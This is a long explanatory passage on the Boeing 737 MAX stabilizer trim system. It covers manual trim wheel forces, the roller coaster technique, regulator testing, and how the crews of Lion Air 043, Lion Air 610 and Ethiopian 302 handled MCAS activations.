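This covers a stuck thumb switch as well as a faulty FCC, but it adds steps to remember and in some cases allows a short second runaway. Step 2 is impossible on the MAX.

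One airline pilot, posting anonymously in the forum thread, remembered something similar. He wrote that his airline used to have a longer runaway procedure, which demanded more knowledge of the system, and that it simplified many such procedures from the early 2000s. He wanted the NG wiring back, but thought it would do "absolutely no good" without a procedure closer to the old one. His recollection is hard to reconcile with The Seattle Times's report that the manuals had never included the option to use the switches separately. He did not list the old steps, so it is hard to give his memory much weight against that report, though his point about training does not depend on that memory.

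Boeing's appeal to the established procedure has a further weakness, which comes from the column cutout. On the NG, a crew that gave up the thumb switches usually had little left to repair, because pulling back had already stopped the runaway. In the earlier comparison of the two aircraft, the NG was 0.18 degrees out of trim when the column stopped the stabilizer. At 15 turns of the wheel per degree, that is

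0.18 × 15 ≈ 3 turns.

The MAX needed 37. Moving both switches did little harm on earlier 737s, which limited the mistrim before the pilots reached for the switches. Boeing kept the procedure for the MAX, where MCAS bypassed that limit and the pilots could no longer keep the thumb switches working by leaving one cutout switch alone.

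## How hard is it to turn the trim wheel by hand at high speed?

Thirty-seven turns of the trim wheel would be tedious but manageable on a parked 737, where a push of about nine pounds on the handle is enough to turn it. On a test rig set to 340 knots with the stabilizer 1.5 units out of trim, participants could not turn the wheel with one hand. Flight 302 was flying at that speed and was further out of trim.

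### From the handle to the tail

The wheel turns the jackscrew through its cables, and lowering the front edge of the stabilizer trims the aircraft nose-up. The stabilizer tilts about a fixed pivot, which Satcom Guru places about a third of the way back from that edge. The elevators have hydraulic actuators and electric trim has a motor, but nothing between the handle and the tail adds to the strength of the pilot's arm. At 15 turns per unit, a single turn moves the stabilizer by about 0.07 of a degree. Removing 2 units of mistrim takes

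2 × 15 = 30 turns.

Moving the stabilizer 2 degrees by hand takes 30 turns of the wheel, or half a minute at a brisk turn per second. The thumb switches, at 0.2 degrees a second, take ten seconds. Flight 302 was 2.5 units out of trim when its crew tried the wheel. The EAIB put the correction at 40 turns, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*, slightly more than the 37.5 expected at 15 turns per unit.

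Earlier 737s needed fewer turns of the trim wheel, a point the British Airline Pilots' Association (BALPA) raised with the FAA in 2020. Aviation Week's *Concerns Expressed Over 737 MAX Redundancy, Manual Trim* reports that one unit of trim took about ten turns on the 737 Classic, the generation before the NG. Boeing then fitted a smaller wheel to make room for new cockpit displays, and one unit now takes about fifteen turns. Moving the stabilizer from the full nose-down stop to level takes about 60 turns.

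BALPA argued that the smaller wheel made manual trimming harder still. It certainly made it longer. Whether it also made the handle heavier is less clear, because the extra turns work in the pilot's favour. Moving the stabilizer one unit against a given load takes a fixed amount of work, apart from friction, and that work is the force on the handle multiplied by the distance the handle travels. With *r* for the radius of the handle's circle and *N* for the turns per unit, the force is proportional to

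1 ÷ (*r* × *N*).

Boeing raised *N* by half, so the handle became harder to turn only if Boeing also cut the radius *r* by more than a third. Without the old and new radii, nobody can tell whether it did.

### Why pulling on the column makes the wheel heavier

The stabilizer pivots like a seesaw, with the jackscrew holding its front end and the elevator attached to its rear. When a pilot pulls the column back, the air pushes the rear down, which forces the front up against the jackscrew. To trim nose-up, the pilot has to pull the front down against that load.

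In a nose-down mistrim, then, one pilot's effort to hold the nose up makes the other pilot's job at the wheel harder. The size of the effect follows from the balance equation for the elevator, *k* × *e* = *m*. Let *q* be the pressure of the oncoming air, which rises with the square of the airspeed. The elevator's push on the jackscrew is proportional to *q* × *e*, and holding the aircraft level requires *e* = *m* ÷ *k*, so

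elevator load on the jackscrew ∝ *q* × *m* ÷ *k*.

Doubling the mistrim doubles this load. So does flying 41 per cent faster. Between 220 knots and 340 knots, the maximum operating speed, the pressure of the air rises by a factor of

(340 ÷ 220)² ≈ 2.4.

The force on the handle grows less steeply than that because part of it is friction in the cables and the screw, which is present even when the aircraft is parked.

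Lemme published this explanation on Satcom Guru in April 2019, using drawings of the NG that he believed also represented the MAX. He redrew the airflow after a commenter pointed out that the wing deflects air down onto the tail, but later went back to the simpler version for flight with the flaps up. The Air Current (2019), a trade publication that interviewed him, first wrote that the loads on the stabilizer and the elevator combined to jam the screw. It then corrected the article because the elevator load alone is enough to overwhelm a pilot turning the trim wheel.

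The electric motor can move the stabilizer against far heavier loads than a pilot can by hand. Lemme writes that Boeing designed the motor not to stall even in a severe mistrim. The thumb switches would therefore still have worked under a load that made the wheel impossible to turn by hand, if the cutout switches had not disconnected them.

### What the Ethiopian investigators measured

The EAIB's *Interim Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-8 (MAX) Registered ET-AVJ* (2020) describes two sets of trials. Magnis (2020), a contributor to a pilots' forum, copied out the results, partly in paraphrase, in *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*.

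The first set used a full flight simulator of the MAX, of the kind in which airlines train crews. At each of three speeds, the participants found the setting at which the aircraft flew hands-off, moved the stabilizer away from it, and tried to turn the wheel. They graded the result on a four-step scale:

- A: the wheel would not move.
- B: the wheel barely moved, and the pilot could not complete one turn.
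- C: the wheel moved with great difficulty, and the pilot could not complete two turns.
- D: the wheel moved with some difficulty, and the pilot completed two turns.

With 2.5 units of mistrim, the grades were B at 220 knots and A at both 250 and 300 knots. Flight 302 had about that much mistrim at a much higher speed, and the EAIB concluded that even at 220 knots its crew would not have managed one full turn of the trim wheel.

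The copied table also lists grades of C and D at 220 knots, beside numbers it labels as mistrim. Those numbers look like stabilizer settings, since at all three speeds they lie exactly 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 units below the hands-off value. If they are, the wheel became easier to turn as the mistrim grew. That contradicts the EAIB's finding that the force rose with mistrim, so there is probably an error in the table or the copy. This doubt does not extend to the three grades at 2.5 units, because Aviation Week separately reports the conclusion that the wheel was "not movable" above 220 knots at that mistrim or more.

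The second set of trials measured forces on a flight controls test rig. On the ground setting, the rig closely matched a real aircraft. It could simulate no more than 1.5 units of mistrim.

| Rig setting | Mistrim | Expected force | Recorded force | What participants found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground, 0 knots | None | 10 lb | 9.3 lb | Easy |
| 12,000 ft, 250 knots | None | 15 lb | About 15 lb | Harder, but possible with one hand |
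| 12,000 ft, 340 knots | None | 21 lb | 21 lb | Jerky and straining, enough to affect speech; 15 turns would be tiring |
| 15,000 ft, 340 knots | 1.5 units | 35 lb | 30–40 lb | Impossible with one hand; possible but awkward with two |

As the third row shows, the wheel was a strain to turn at maximum speed even with the aircraft perfectly in trim, so speed alone accounts for a good part of the difficulty.

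The participants agreed that the wheel would be harder again in the accident case, which the rig could not reproduce. The measurements allow a rough estimate of how much harder. Take 9.3 pounds as friction. At 340 knots the air adds about 11.7 pounds with no mistrim, and 1.5 units of mistrim add another 14 or so, which is 9.3 pounds per unit. If both of those parts scale with the square of the speed *V* in knots, the force in pounds is about

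9.3 + (*V* ÷ 340)² × (11.7 + 9.3*m*).

The formula gives 15.6 pounds for the in-trim test at 250 knots, where the rig recorded 15. For flight 302, at 340 knots and 2.5 units, it gives 44 pounds, or between 36 and 53 pounds given the spread in the fourth trial. This estimate extrapolates from four trials and assumes that the load keeps rising linearly with mistrim.

The same formula gives a wheel force of only 28 pounds at 250 knots and 2.5 units, where the simulator's wheel would not move at all. On the rig, participants could still turn the wheel with two hands at 30 to 40 pounds. If the simulator participants used one hand, that would explain part of the gap, but the two devices probably also modelled the load differently. In trim at 340 knots, however, participants found the rig heavier than the training simulator. The trials are good evidence that the wheel becomes very heavy or immovable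 in these conditions, but weaker evidence of the exact speed and mistrim at which a given pilot can no longer turn it.

### How much does slowing down help?

The load rises with the square of speed, so flying more slowly reduces it. The reduction is smaller than the square law suggests, because the stabilizer setting needed for hands-off flight also changes with speed. In the EAIB's simulator, that setting was 5.3 units at 300 knots and 6.8 units at 220 knots, so an aircraft whose stabilizer stays in one place gets further out of trim as it slows.

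The table applies the formula above to a stabilizer stuck at 2.3 units, about where it was on flight 302 before the last MCAS activation. The balance point for 340 knots is inferred from the EAIB's figure of 2.5 units of mistrim at that speed.

| Speed | Balance point | Mistrim | Estimated force on the handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 knots | 4.8 units | 2.5 units | 44 lb |
| 300 knots | 5.3 units | 3.0 units | 40 lb |
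| 250 knots | 6.2 units | 3.9 units | 35 lb |
| 220 knots | 6.8 units | 4.5 units | 32 lb |

Slowing from 340 to 220 knots cuts the force needed to turn the wheel by a little over a quarter. If the mistrim had stayed at 2.5 units, the force would have fallen by almost half, to 24 pounds. But the mistrim grows to 4.5 units, so the elevator must deflect 80 per cent more to compensate. A crew already near the limit of the elevator might not be able to hold the nose up at the lower speed. The forces in the table are only as accurate as the formula, but the trade-off between wheel force and elevator deflection does not depend on them.

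Boeing's NG training manual, which Satcom Guru reproduces, told pilots to "accelerate or decelerate towards the in-trim speed" while trimming by hand. This is good advice for a nose-up mistrim, because the in-trim speed is below the current speed and slowing down reduces both the mistrim and the air pressure. It is wrong for a nose-down mistrim, because the in-trim speed is higher and pilots would have to accelerate to reach it. With the stabilizer at 2.3 units, that speed would be far above the aircraft's 340-knot limit, and the wheel would get heavier as the aircraft accelerated towards it.

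### The roller coaster technique

The other remedy is for the pilot to stop pulling back on the column. If the load on the jackscrew comes mostly from the elevator, this removes most of it and the wheel can turn. The nose then drops, so the crew can only do this in short spells. Pilots called this technique the "roller coaster" or the "yo-yo".

A Boeing training manual for the 737-200 from February 1982, which Satcom Guru quotes, describes the technique for an aircraft that needs nose-up trim:

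1. Raise the nose well above the horizon with the elevator.
2. Slowly relax the pull on the column and crank the wheel nose-up.
3. Let the nose fall below the horizon while cranking.
4. Pull the nose up again and repeat until the aircraft is in trim.

The manual offered this technique as a last resort, after other ways of relieving the load had failed. The idea was older than the 737. In May 1961, Boeing's *Airliner* magazine gave 707 pilots much the same instructions, telling them to relax the stick force, crank in some trim, correct the attitude and start again. *Handling the Big Jets*, a 1967 book by D.P. Davies, warned that a heavily loaded elevator could stall even a powered stabilizer drive. Davies advised pilots to keep the trim button pressed and slowly ease off the stick force.

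Releasing the column is more effective on the 737 because a linkage shifts the elevator's neutral position slightly nose-down as the stabilizer moves nose-down. According to Lemme's analysis, the loads that remain on the tail after the column is released help the pilot crank nose-up.

The Air Current found that Boeing left the detailed description of the roller coaster technique out of the training documents for the Classic in the mid-1980s, for the NG in the 1990s and for the MAX. Boeing may have done so because it considered the technique a poor option, having called it the "least desirable" way to recover from a mistrim in a 1975 document. An Australian pilot who had practised it in a 737-200 simulator, and who gave The Air Current the 1982 pages, thought the deletion inexplicable and the information still vital. The NG manual kept only a sentence stating that in extreme cases it might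 be necessary to "aerodynamically relieve the airloads". It did not explain how, so a pilot who had never heard of the roller coaster would have had trouble working it out.

The technique costs height, and the sources give no figure for how much. A worked example gives the scale. Suppose the pilot relaxes the column enough to fly at 0.7 g for five seconds, in which the other pilot manages five turns. The first pilot then pulls at 1.3 g for five seconds to level off. From level flight, that cycle loses

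2 × ½ × (0.3 × 9.81) × 5² ≈ 74 metres, or about 240 feet.

Correcting 2.5 units at five turns a cycle takes eight cycles, which last 80 seconds and lose about 1,900 feet. Later cycles should go faster, since each one reduces the mistrim. The 1982 procedure avoids much of the loss by starting with the nose high, so that the aircraft loses height it has just gained. That works only while the elevator can still raise the nose. If the crew can barely hold the aircraft level a few minutes after take-off, every cycle reduces the height it already has.

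AVweb's *Rollercoaster Technique Could Have Helped 737 MAX Crews* summarises an Aviation Week report on a US crew that tried the rollercoaster technique in 2019, in a 737 simulator set up to match flight 302. The captain had to pull hard to keep the aircraft level, and during this pull the first officer could not move the trim wheel through one full turn. The crew then descended with less elevator, trimmed while the load was low, pulled up to slow the descent, and repeated this until the aircraft was back in trim.

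In the session, the method worked on a simulated 737 in roughly the accident condition, and the failed attempt to turn the wheel agrees with the EAIB's trials. However, only one crew took part, and they knew in advance what was wrong and which technique they would try. The YouTube channel Mentour Pilot and the trade site Leeham News separately tried to show the problem in an NG simulator with a nose-down runaway. The Air Current describes the first officer as nearly out of breath and barely able to crank the wheel. The video stayed online only briefly.

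### What the thumb switches could not reach or reverse

The trim wheel can move the stabilizer beyond the limits of the thumb switches. The switches have a nose-down limit of about 3.9 units with the flaps up, and Satcom Guru gives their nose-up limit as 14.5. They therefore cover 10.6 of the 17.1 units, and the pilot can reach the rest only with the wheel. If the load and speed called for a setting below 3.9 units with the flaps up, the pilot would have to crank the stabilizer there by hand.

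The wheel also matters if a thumb switch fails. Aviation Week's *Input On Proposed MAX Changes Spotlight Broader 737 Fleet Issues* explains that neither pilot's switch can override the other's. If one shorts out and commands nose-down trim, pressing the other nose-up stops the movement but cannot reverse it. The crew then has to use the cutout switches, after which they can reverse the trim only by turning the wheel by hand.

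In that case, the 3.9-unit limit caps the mistrim. In the EAIB's simulator, the balance point at 300 knots was 5.3 units, so a stuck switch could move the stabilizer at most 1.4 units from it. Correcting that by hand would take 21 turns of the wheel at an estimated 29 pounds. At 220 knots, the balance point was 6.8 units, so the mistrim could reach 2.9 units. Both figures are worst cases, because the column cutout still works against a stuck thumb switch and should stop the stabilizer earlier.

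The Allied Pilots Association (APA), which represents American Airlines pilots, asked that the runaway checklist include a note about this failure. The checklist tells pilots to use electric trim to reduce the column force before cutting the trim out. A crew with a shorted switch cannot do that, and the APA wanted crews to know this in advance.

### How regulators tested the wheel before the MAX returned

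The FAA flight-tested the manual trim forces in mid-2019 and marked the subject for further review, according to Aviation Week. A contributor to the forum thread *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures* relayed a September 2019 presentation by Patrick Ky, director of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which also listed excessive forces on the manual trim wheel during a stabilizer runaway as a concern. The contributor could not see an easy fix and thought software could at best make a runaway extremely unlikely.

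The FAA then required Boeing to analyse and test the forces. The work had several parts:

- Boeing used a simulator model to predict the force on the wheel at each combination of air pressure and mistrim.
- Boeing checked the predictions in flight tests, which the FAA oversaw.
- Boeing built a mockup of the trim wheels to measure how hard pilots could push. The FAA says that the people tested were a cross-section of men and women of different body sizes.
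- FAA pilots made their own flight tests, both to confirm the calculated forces and to judge whether a crew could control the aircraft.

The flight tests went up to the maximum operating speed and used the most demanding aircraft configurations. The FAA says they included mistrims "well beyond" anything a failure of the new MCAS could produce. It concluded that turning the wheel required no exceptional skill or strength.

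EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) also found the maximum forces acceptable, but assumed that the new software would stop a runaway that the crew could not easily recover from by hand, and that crews would have the revised procedures and new training. EASA took part fully in all the related tests except the one for a failure it calls "trim re-sync". For that failure, it relied partly on other authorities' testing because the pandemic had limited its pilots' access to Boeing's engineering simulator, and it promised to complete the work after the aircraft returned to service.

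Neither regulator ordered a change to the wheel, its gearing or the cables between Ky's presentation and EASA's approval. The two positions are still consistent because they concern different situations. In 2019 EASA was concerned with the force after a runaway like those in the accidents. In 2021 it was considering the force after the largest mistrim that the new software would allow. The approval depends on how well that software limits the mistrim, and is little evidence of whether a pilot could turn the wheel in the condition that flight 302 reached. The FAA's phrase "well beyond" does not settle that either, since it describes the tests only relative to the new MCAS and gives no mistrim in units.

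### The objections, and the FAA's reply

In August 2020, the FAA published its proposed conditions for the MAX's return, and many of the comments concerned manual trim. Regulators, pilot unions and members of the public made four main complaints.

The General Civil Aviation Authority of the United Arab Emirates (GCAA) wrote that the forces needed to turn the trim wheel by hand "were certified by analysis and not by flight testing", or by tests on other 737 models. It wanted crews to experience a heavy wheel in training, and it asked the FAA and Boeing for the data. A representative of an American pilots' group told Aviation Week that the group had asked for the results of the 2019 flight tests soon after the FAA completed them, but the FAA had not supplied them.

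Pilots also objected that the advice on speed was vague. Boeing proposed a note advising crews to consider slowing down to reduce the air loads. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), whose members fly the MAX at United and several other airlines, pointed out that the note did not specify how much to slow down, and asked for a target speed. The estimates above suggest that ALPA had a point, because slowing from 340 to 300 knots reduces the force by only about a tenth, and a crew that slows a great deal needs much more elevator. A single target speed might be hard to set, however, because the best speed would depend on the mistrim.

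The APA and ALPA asked Boeing to put the roller coaster technique back in the manual. In the APA's version, which was milder than the one from 1982, if slowing down did not free the trim wheel, the crew was to slowly relax the pull on the column until the wheel turned.

The fourth complaint was that the revised checklists told crews both pilots might have to turn the wheel together. A draft training aid from Boeing showed each pilot cranking with one hand and flying with the other. BALPA called this "extremely undesirable" and wrote that no flight control system should need both pilots at any stage, "let alone in an emergency". ALPA pointed out that airlines train crews to split the work in an emergency, with one pilot flying while the other reads and carries out the checklists, so if both are cranking, nobody is handling the checklists. ALPA wanted Boeing to change the design unless it could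 show that a situation needing both pilots was extremely improbable.

The FAA answered these comments together and did not change its rule in response. It attributed the heavy wheel on flight 302 to a large mistrim combined with excessive speed. It said the new software limits the mistrim so that a pilot can always control pitch with the column alone, and it described the analysis, strength measurements and flight tests. It also said crews would not need "any special or unique handling techniques", which would include the roller-coaster maneuver. According to the FAA, the new runaway procedure had steps to keep the forces down, and training would cover how to use the wheel effectively. One member of the public had suggested a yearly strength test for pilots, which the FAA's finding on strength implied was unnecessary.

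This reply answers the GCAA well on testing, because by November 2020 the FAA had checked the forces against flight tests as well as analysis. But it provides too little data. It gives no force in pounds, no mistrim in units and no speed at which the wheel becomes manageable, so an airline or a foreign regulator would have had to take the conclusion on trust. Publishing a table of forces by speed and mistrim would have resolved most of what the GCAA and ALPA complained about, without changing the design.

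If the FAA's claim about the software is correct, it has the better argument on the roller coaster technique. A crew that can hold the nose with the column and has only a small mistrim to correct has no reason to start a series of dives. Even so, the short note the APA wanted would have been easy to add. Crews need the technique only when something has gone wrong in a way the designers did not expect, and the NG, which does not have the new software, uses the same runaway checklist.

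The FAA's reply on manual trim forces does not address the objection to two-pilot trimming. The FAA could say that the case is now very unlikely, but ALPA had asked for a demonstration of exactly that. Under Boeing's arrangement, two pilots sharing an estimated 44-pound load would each push with about 22 pounds for nearly 40 turns, with only one hand left for the column. That is close to the 21 pounds that rig participants found a strain with the aircraft in trim. Crews need the second pilot at the wheel only when it is very heavy, which in a nose-down mistrim is also when they most need both hands to hold the nose up.

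## Could the crews have recovered with the controls they had?

On three MAX flights within five months, a false angle-of-attack reading triggered MCAS, and only one of the crews landed the plane. All three crews had the same thumb switches, cutout switches and trim wheel, so comparing the flights is a rough test of which controls worked and when.

| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
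|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 October 2018 | 29 October 2018 | 10 March 2019 |
| MCAS activations | 12 before cutout | More than 20 | 2 before cutout, 1 during it without effect, 1 after |
| Time taken to cut out the trim | 3 min 40 s | Never cut out | 38 s |
| Hand wheel | Worked for the rest of the flight | Not used | Would not turn |
| Outcome | Landed at Jakarta | Crashed | Crashed |

### Lion Air 043: slow to cut out, but close to trim

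Flight 043 left Denpasar on the evening of 28 October 2018 in the aircraft that crashed the next morning as flight 610. A third pilot, who had no flying duties, was also in the cockpit. After twelve MCAS activations, the captain moved the stabilizer trim cutout switches to CUTOUT. According to the Indonesian investigators, he then returned them to normal, but the nose-down trim resumed almost at once, so he moved them back to CUTOUT and left them there. The crew trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight to Jakarta.

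The crew could turn the trim wheel by hand, so the stabilizer was probably fairly close to balance when the captain cut power to the trim motor. The pilots had spent more than three minutes countering MCAS with the thumb switches, which reversed most of its trim before they stopped using them. Nobody had told them to use the thumb switches before the cutout, and their delay in finding the cutout may have helped them.

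The next crew learned little of this. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) describes an incomplete defect entry after the flight and an unrepaired fault. KNKT also said Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after the earlier faults, according to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* (2019).

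### Lion Air 610: electric trim without the cutout

Flight 610 lasted about 13 minutes, and for much of that time the captain countered MCAS with the thumb switches alone.

The crew could also stop MCAS by extending the flaps, because it worked only with the flaps up. Early in the flight they extended them again for a couple of minutes, and the nose-down commands stopped until the crew retracted the flaps. The pilots had no reason to connect the commands to the flaps, because their manuals didn't mention MCAS.

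The crews also had the runaway stabilizer checklist, which led to the cutout switches, but it was for uncommanded trim that "occurs continuously". On flight 610 the trim stopped whenever the captain pressed his switch and started again five seconds after he let go. A pilot could reasonably have decided that this was a different fault.

The captain's method worked only while the pilot flying kept it up, and the first officer, who took over near the end, pressed the trim switches only briefly each time. It is hard to say whether he misread the situation or was trimming in short bursts, as pilots normally do.

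### What Boeing and the FAA told pilots in November 2018

Boeing sent operators a bulletin on 6 November 2018, and the FAA issued an emergency directive a day later, as AIN's *Emergency AD Addresses Faulty Sensors in Boeing 737 Max* (2018) reported. The bulletin described nose-down trim in increments of up to ten seconds. Boeing wrote that pilots could stop and reverse the trim with the thumb switches, but that it might restart five seconds after they let go. The bulletin did not use the name MCAS.

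The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2018) warned of repeated nose-down commands that could lead to "significant altitude loss, and possible impact with terrain". It put the existing runaway procedure into the flight manual, in this order:

1. Disengage the autopilot, and control pitch with the column and with main electric trim "as required".
2. If relaxing the column causes the trim to move, set the cutout switches to CUTOUT.
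3. If the runaway continues, hold the trim wheel against rotation and trim by hand.

A passage specific to the MAX then listed the signs of a false AOA reading, including a stick shaker on one side only, disagreeing airspeeds, increasing nose-down force on the column and an autopilot that would not engage. If nose-down trim came with any of these, the crew were to run the procedure and leave the switches at CUTOUT for the rest of the flight.

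The advice about order came at the end, in a note that pilots *can* use electric trim to take the force off the column before moving the switches. The FAA did not make this a step or explain the reason for it. Neither document included a warning that the wheel might be too heavy to turn if a crew moved the switches first. In fact, the note listed manual trim as available both before and after the cutout.

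A careful reader could still find the right sequence in the directive, because step 1 mentions electric trim before step 2 mentions the switches. But "as required" leaves the pilot to decide how much to trim, and a pilot who has just watched the trim run away will want to get to step 2. The directive does not list the flaps as a remedy.

### Ethiopian 302, second by second

The crew of flight 302 had these instructions, at least nominally. The captain was 29, with 8,122 flying hours, 1,417 of them in command of a 737 and 103 on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours. The table uses flight recorder data from the final report of the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB), *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). Times are UTC, and the airspeeds come from the right-hand instruments, which the broken sensor did not affect.

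| Time | What happened | Stabilizer (units) | Airspeed (knots) | New alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Left AOA reading fails after lift-off | 5.6 | | Captain's stick shaker, which lasts until near the end |
| 05:39:23 | Autopilot engages at the third attempt | 5.6 to 4.6 | | |
| 05:39:56 | Autopilot disconnects by itself | 4.6 | | Autopilot warning |
| 05:40:00 | First MCAS activation, 9 s | 4.6 to 2.1 | 267 | "Don't sink"; PULL UP on both displays |
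| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for 2 s | 2.1 to 2.3 | | |
| 05:40:22 | Second activation, about 7 s | 2.3 to 0.4 | | "Don't sink"; PULL UP |
| 05:40:28 | Captain trims nose-up for 9 s | 0.4 to 2.3 | | |
| 05:40:38 | Switches to CUTOUT | 2.3 | 332 | |
| 05:40:43 | Third activation; nothing moves | 2.3 | | |
| 05:41:21 | Speed passes the 340-knot limit | 2.3 | 340 | Overspeed warning, which lasts to the end |
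| 05:41:49 | First officer tries the hand wheel | 2.3 | Above 340 | |
| 05:43:11 | Power is back; two short nose-up presses | 2.3 | 367 | Autopilot warning |
| 05:43:21 | Fourth activation, 5 s | 2.3 to 1.0 | | "Terrain, pull up" at 05:43:36 |
| 05:43:44 | Recording ends | | 500 | |

The 0.4-unit low point comes from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019). The engines ran at about 94 per cent N1 (fan speed) from take-off through most of the flight, and the throttles never moved.

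Part of the mistrim developed before MCAS first acted. The captain responded to the stick shaker by lowering the nose from 15 degrees to 7 or 8, and then tried three times to engage the autopilot. When it engaged, it used a false minimum speed above 340 knots, calculated from the broken sensor. It trimmed nose-down from 5.6 units to 4.6 to reach that speed, which put the aircraft into a descent of about 1,400 feet a minute. The EAIB's simulator figures put the trim setting that balances the aircraft at 267 knots near 5.9 units. On that basis, the aircraft was already about 1.3 units out of trim before MCAS first acted, and the captain was pulling with 50 to 75 pounds of force.

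Thirty-eight seconds passed between the first activation and the cutout. In that time the first officer made three radio calls about the departure route. The captain said "cut it" in a mixture of Amharic and English during the second activation, then told the first officer several times to trim with him. The first officer asked twice whether to use the stabilizer cutout and moved the switches after the captain agreed.

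For the next two and a half minutes the pilots held the aircraft with the column, pulling with an average force of 94 pounds. The nose rose when both pulled and fell when only one did. The aircraft still climbed from 1,500 to 6,200 feet above the airfield. Pilots who repeated this in a simulator for the EAIB could also raise the nose when both pulled, but the investigators called the force "unbearable for the duration held", according to FlightGlobal.

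The Ethiopian crew tried the trim wheel once and gave up after about four seconds of audible strain. AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* suggested that the first officer might have meant the electric switches when he offered to trim "manually". The transcript in the final report makes that unlikely, because the microphone picked up a click like the sound of the wheel's handle folding out. According to Aviation Week, Boeing calculated that turning the wheel at that moment required 42 to 53 pounds of force.

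At 05:42:54 both pilots read out "left alpha vane", a message about a heating fault on the failed sensor. They had found the right part of the aircraft, but the message did not indicate a problem with the trim.

Fourteen seconds later the captain said "put them up", and the recorder picked up a sound like the cutout switches returning to normal. He then ordered the autopilot engaged. The crew may have restored power so that the autopilot could do the trimming, with the two short presses on the thumb switches an afterthought, but the EAIB does not say why they did it. Restoring power violated the directive's instruction to leave the switches at CUTOUT, the only one that allowed no exceptions.

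### Three investigators and one flight recorder

The EAIB's final report, published on 23 December 2022, gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS in response to a false AOA input, and describes the system's activation as "unrecoverable". The contributing factors include MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, Boeing's assumptions about pilots, training that left out MCAS, and questions from the airline that Boeing did not answer. The report lists no crew action as a cause or contributing factor.

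Two other agencies asked Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau, the EAIB, for a fuller account of the crew's performance. The NTSB took part in the investigation because the aircraft was built in the United States, and France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, had read out the recorders at Ethiopia's request. Both had seen drafts of the report from January 2021. When the EAIB did not provide a fuller account, they asked it to append their comments. It published the report without the BEA's text and with a link to a different document. BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* gives its side of the dispute.

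AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) calls the dispute over the EAIB's report a rare fracture among agencies that investigate a crash together. The BEA (2023) accepts the EAIB's findings on what MCAS did, and the NTSB does not dispute Boeing's part in the crash. The agencies disagree more narrowly, over whether the crew could still have saved the aircraft and whether a report should list what the crew did not do.

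### Would more electric trim have been enough?

The NTSB holds that correct crew action under the procedures of the time "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane", as quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. It argues in part that the control forces would have stayed manageable if the captain had trimmed nose-up until the column was light before cutting out electric trim.

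The flight data allow a check. In the nine-second press the stabilizer went from 0.4 units to 2.3, which is

1.9 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.21 units a second,

close to the 0.2 used so far for the thumb switches. At 340 knots the stabilizer was 2.5 units short of balance, so the captain needed

2.5 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 12 seconds

more. Earlier estimates from the EAIB's rig trials put the force on the wheel at about 9.3 pounds for each unit of mistrim at that speed. Each extra second on the thumb switches would therefore have taken about 2 pounds off the wheel. Five more seconds would have brought the mistrim down to about 1.5 units, where participants on the rig could turn the wheel with two hands.

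He could also have stopped the sequence earlier. If he had held the trim switch from the end of the first activation at 05:40:09, the stabilizer would have been back at 4.6 units by about 05:40:21, and MCAS could not have acted while he held it. Once he released the switch, the first officer would have had five seconds to cut power to the stabilizer trim motor before MCAS could activate again. Both steps would have been complete well before the crew actually moved the cutout switches.

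The aircraft was high enough to recover. When the crew cut out the electric trim, it was 1,500 feet above the airfield and climbing slowly, and the "Don't sink" warnings had stopped.

During those 38 seconds, MCAS moved the stabilizer for 16 seconds, the captain trimmed it back for 11, and it did not move for the other 11. Trimming back through those idle 11 seconds at 0.21 units a second would have moved the stabilizer another 2.3 units. That would have returned it from 2.3 units, where the crew cut out the electric trim, to the 4.6 units at which MCAS had started, so the NTSB is right about the physics.

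In the analysis reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the EAIB argues that trimming before cutout was an option in a note and matched neither the checklist steps nor the pilots' training. Pilots had practised moving the cutout switches at once and then trimming with the wheel. The EAIB adds that a normal press on the thumb switch lasts two or three seconds, as the captain's first press did. Crews recreating flight 302 in Boeing's engineering simulator felt it was instinctive to keep trimming until the control force went away, but they agreed that this took a longer press than any in routine flying.

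That last finding supports both sides. The heavy column was a signal to keep trimming, and pilots could respond to it without knowing about MCAS. The captain was still pulling with 80 pounds of force when the crew used the cutout switches. But the simulator crews knew what had happened on the flight and did not have to fear for their lives.

It is also uncertain whether the captain chose to stop trimming. According to the EAIB, he released the switch at 05:40:37, a second before the cutout, but the BEA places the cutout during the nine seconds of trimming. The flight recorder data can't show which account is right, because the recorder registers the pilots' trim commands only while both cutout switches are in the normal position. The data would look the same whether the captain released the switch or the first officer cut the power while he was still pressing it. If the BEA's timing is right,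 the captain may have been trimming as the NTSB says he should have when the first officer, with his agreement, cut power to the electric trim.

The EAIB noticed that the captain's trimming ended each time between 2.26 and 2.38 units, and it could not explain why. The first officer's use of the trim switches could account for at most one of those occasions.

The crew's actions in the last ten seconds before the fourth activation are harder to excuse. They had electric trim again from 05:43:11, and the aircraft was 6,200 feet above the airfield. Holding the switch for twelve seconds would have put the aircraft back in balance, but they pressed it only twice, briefly. As the fourth activation ended, the nose dropped from half a degree above the horizon to nearly 8 degrees below it in three and a half seconds.

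### How much did speed and thrust matter?

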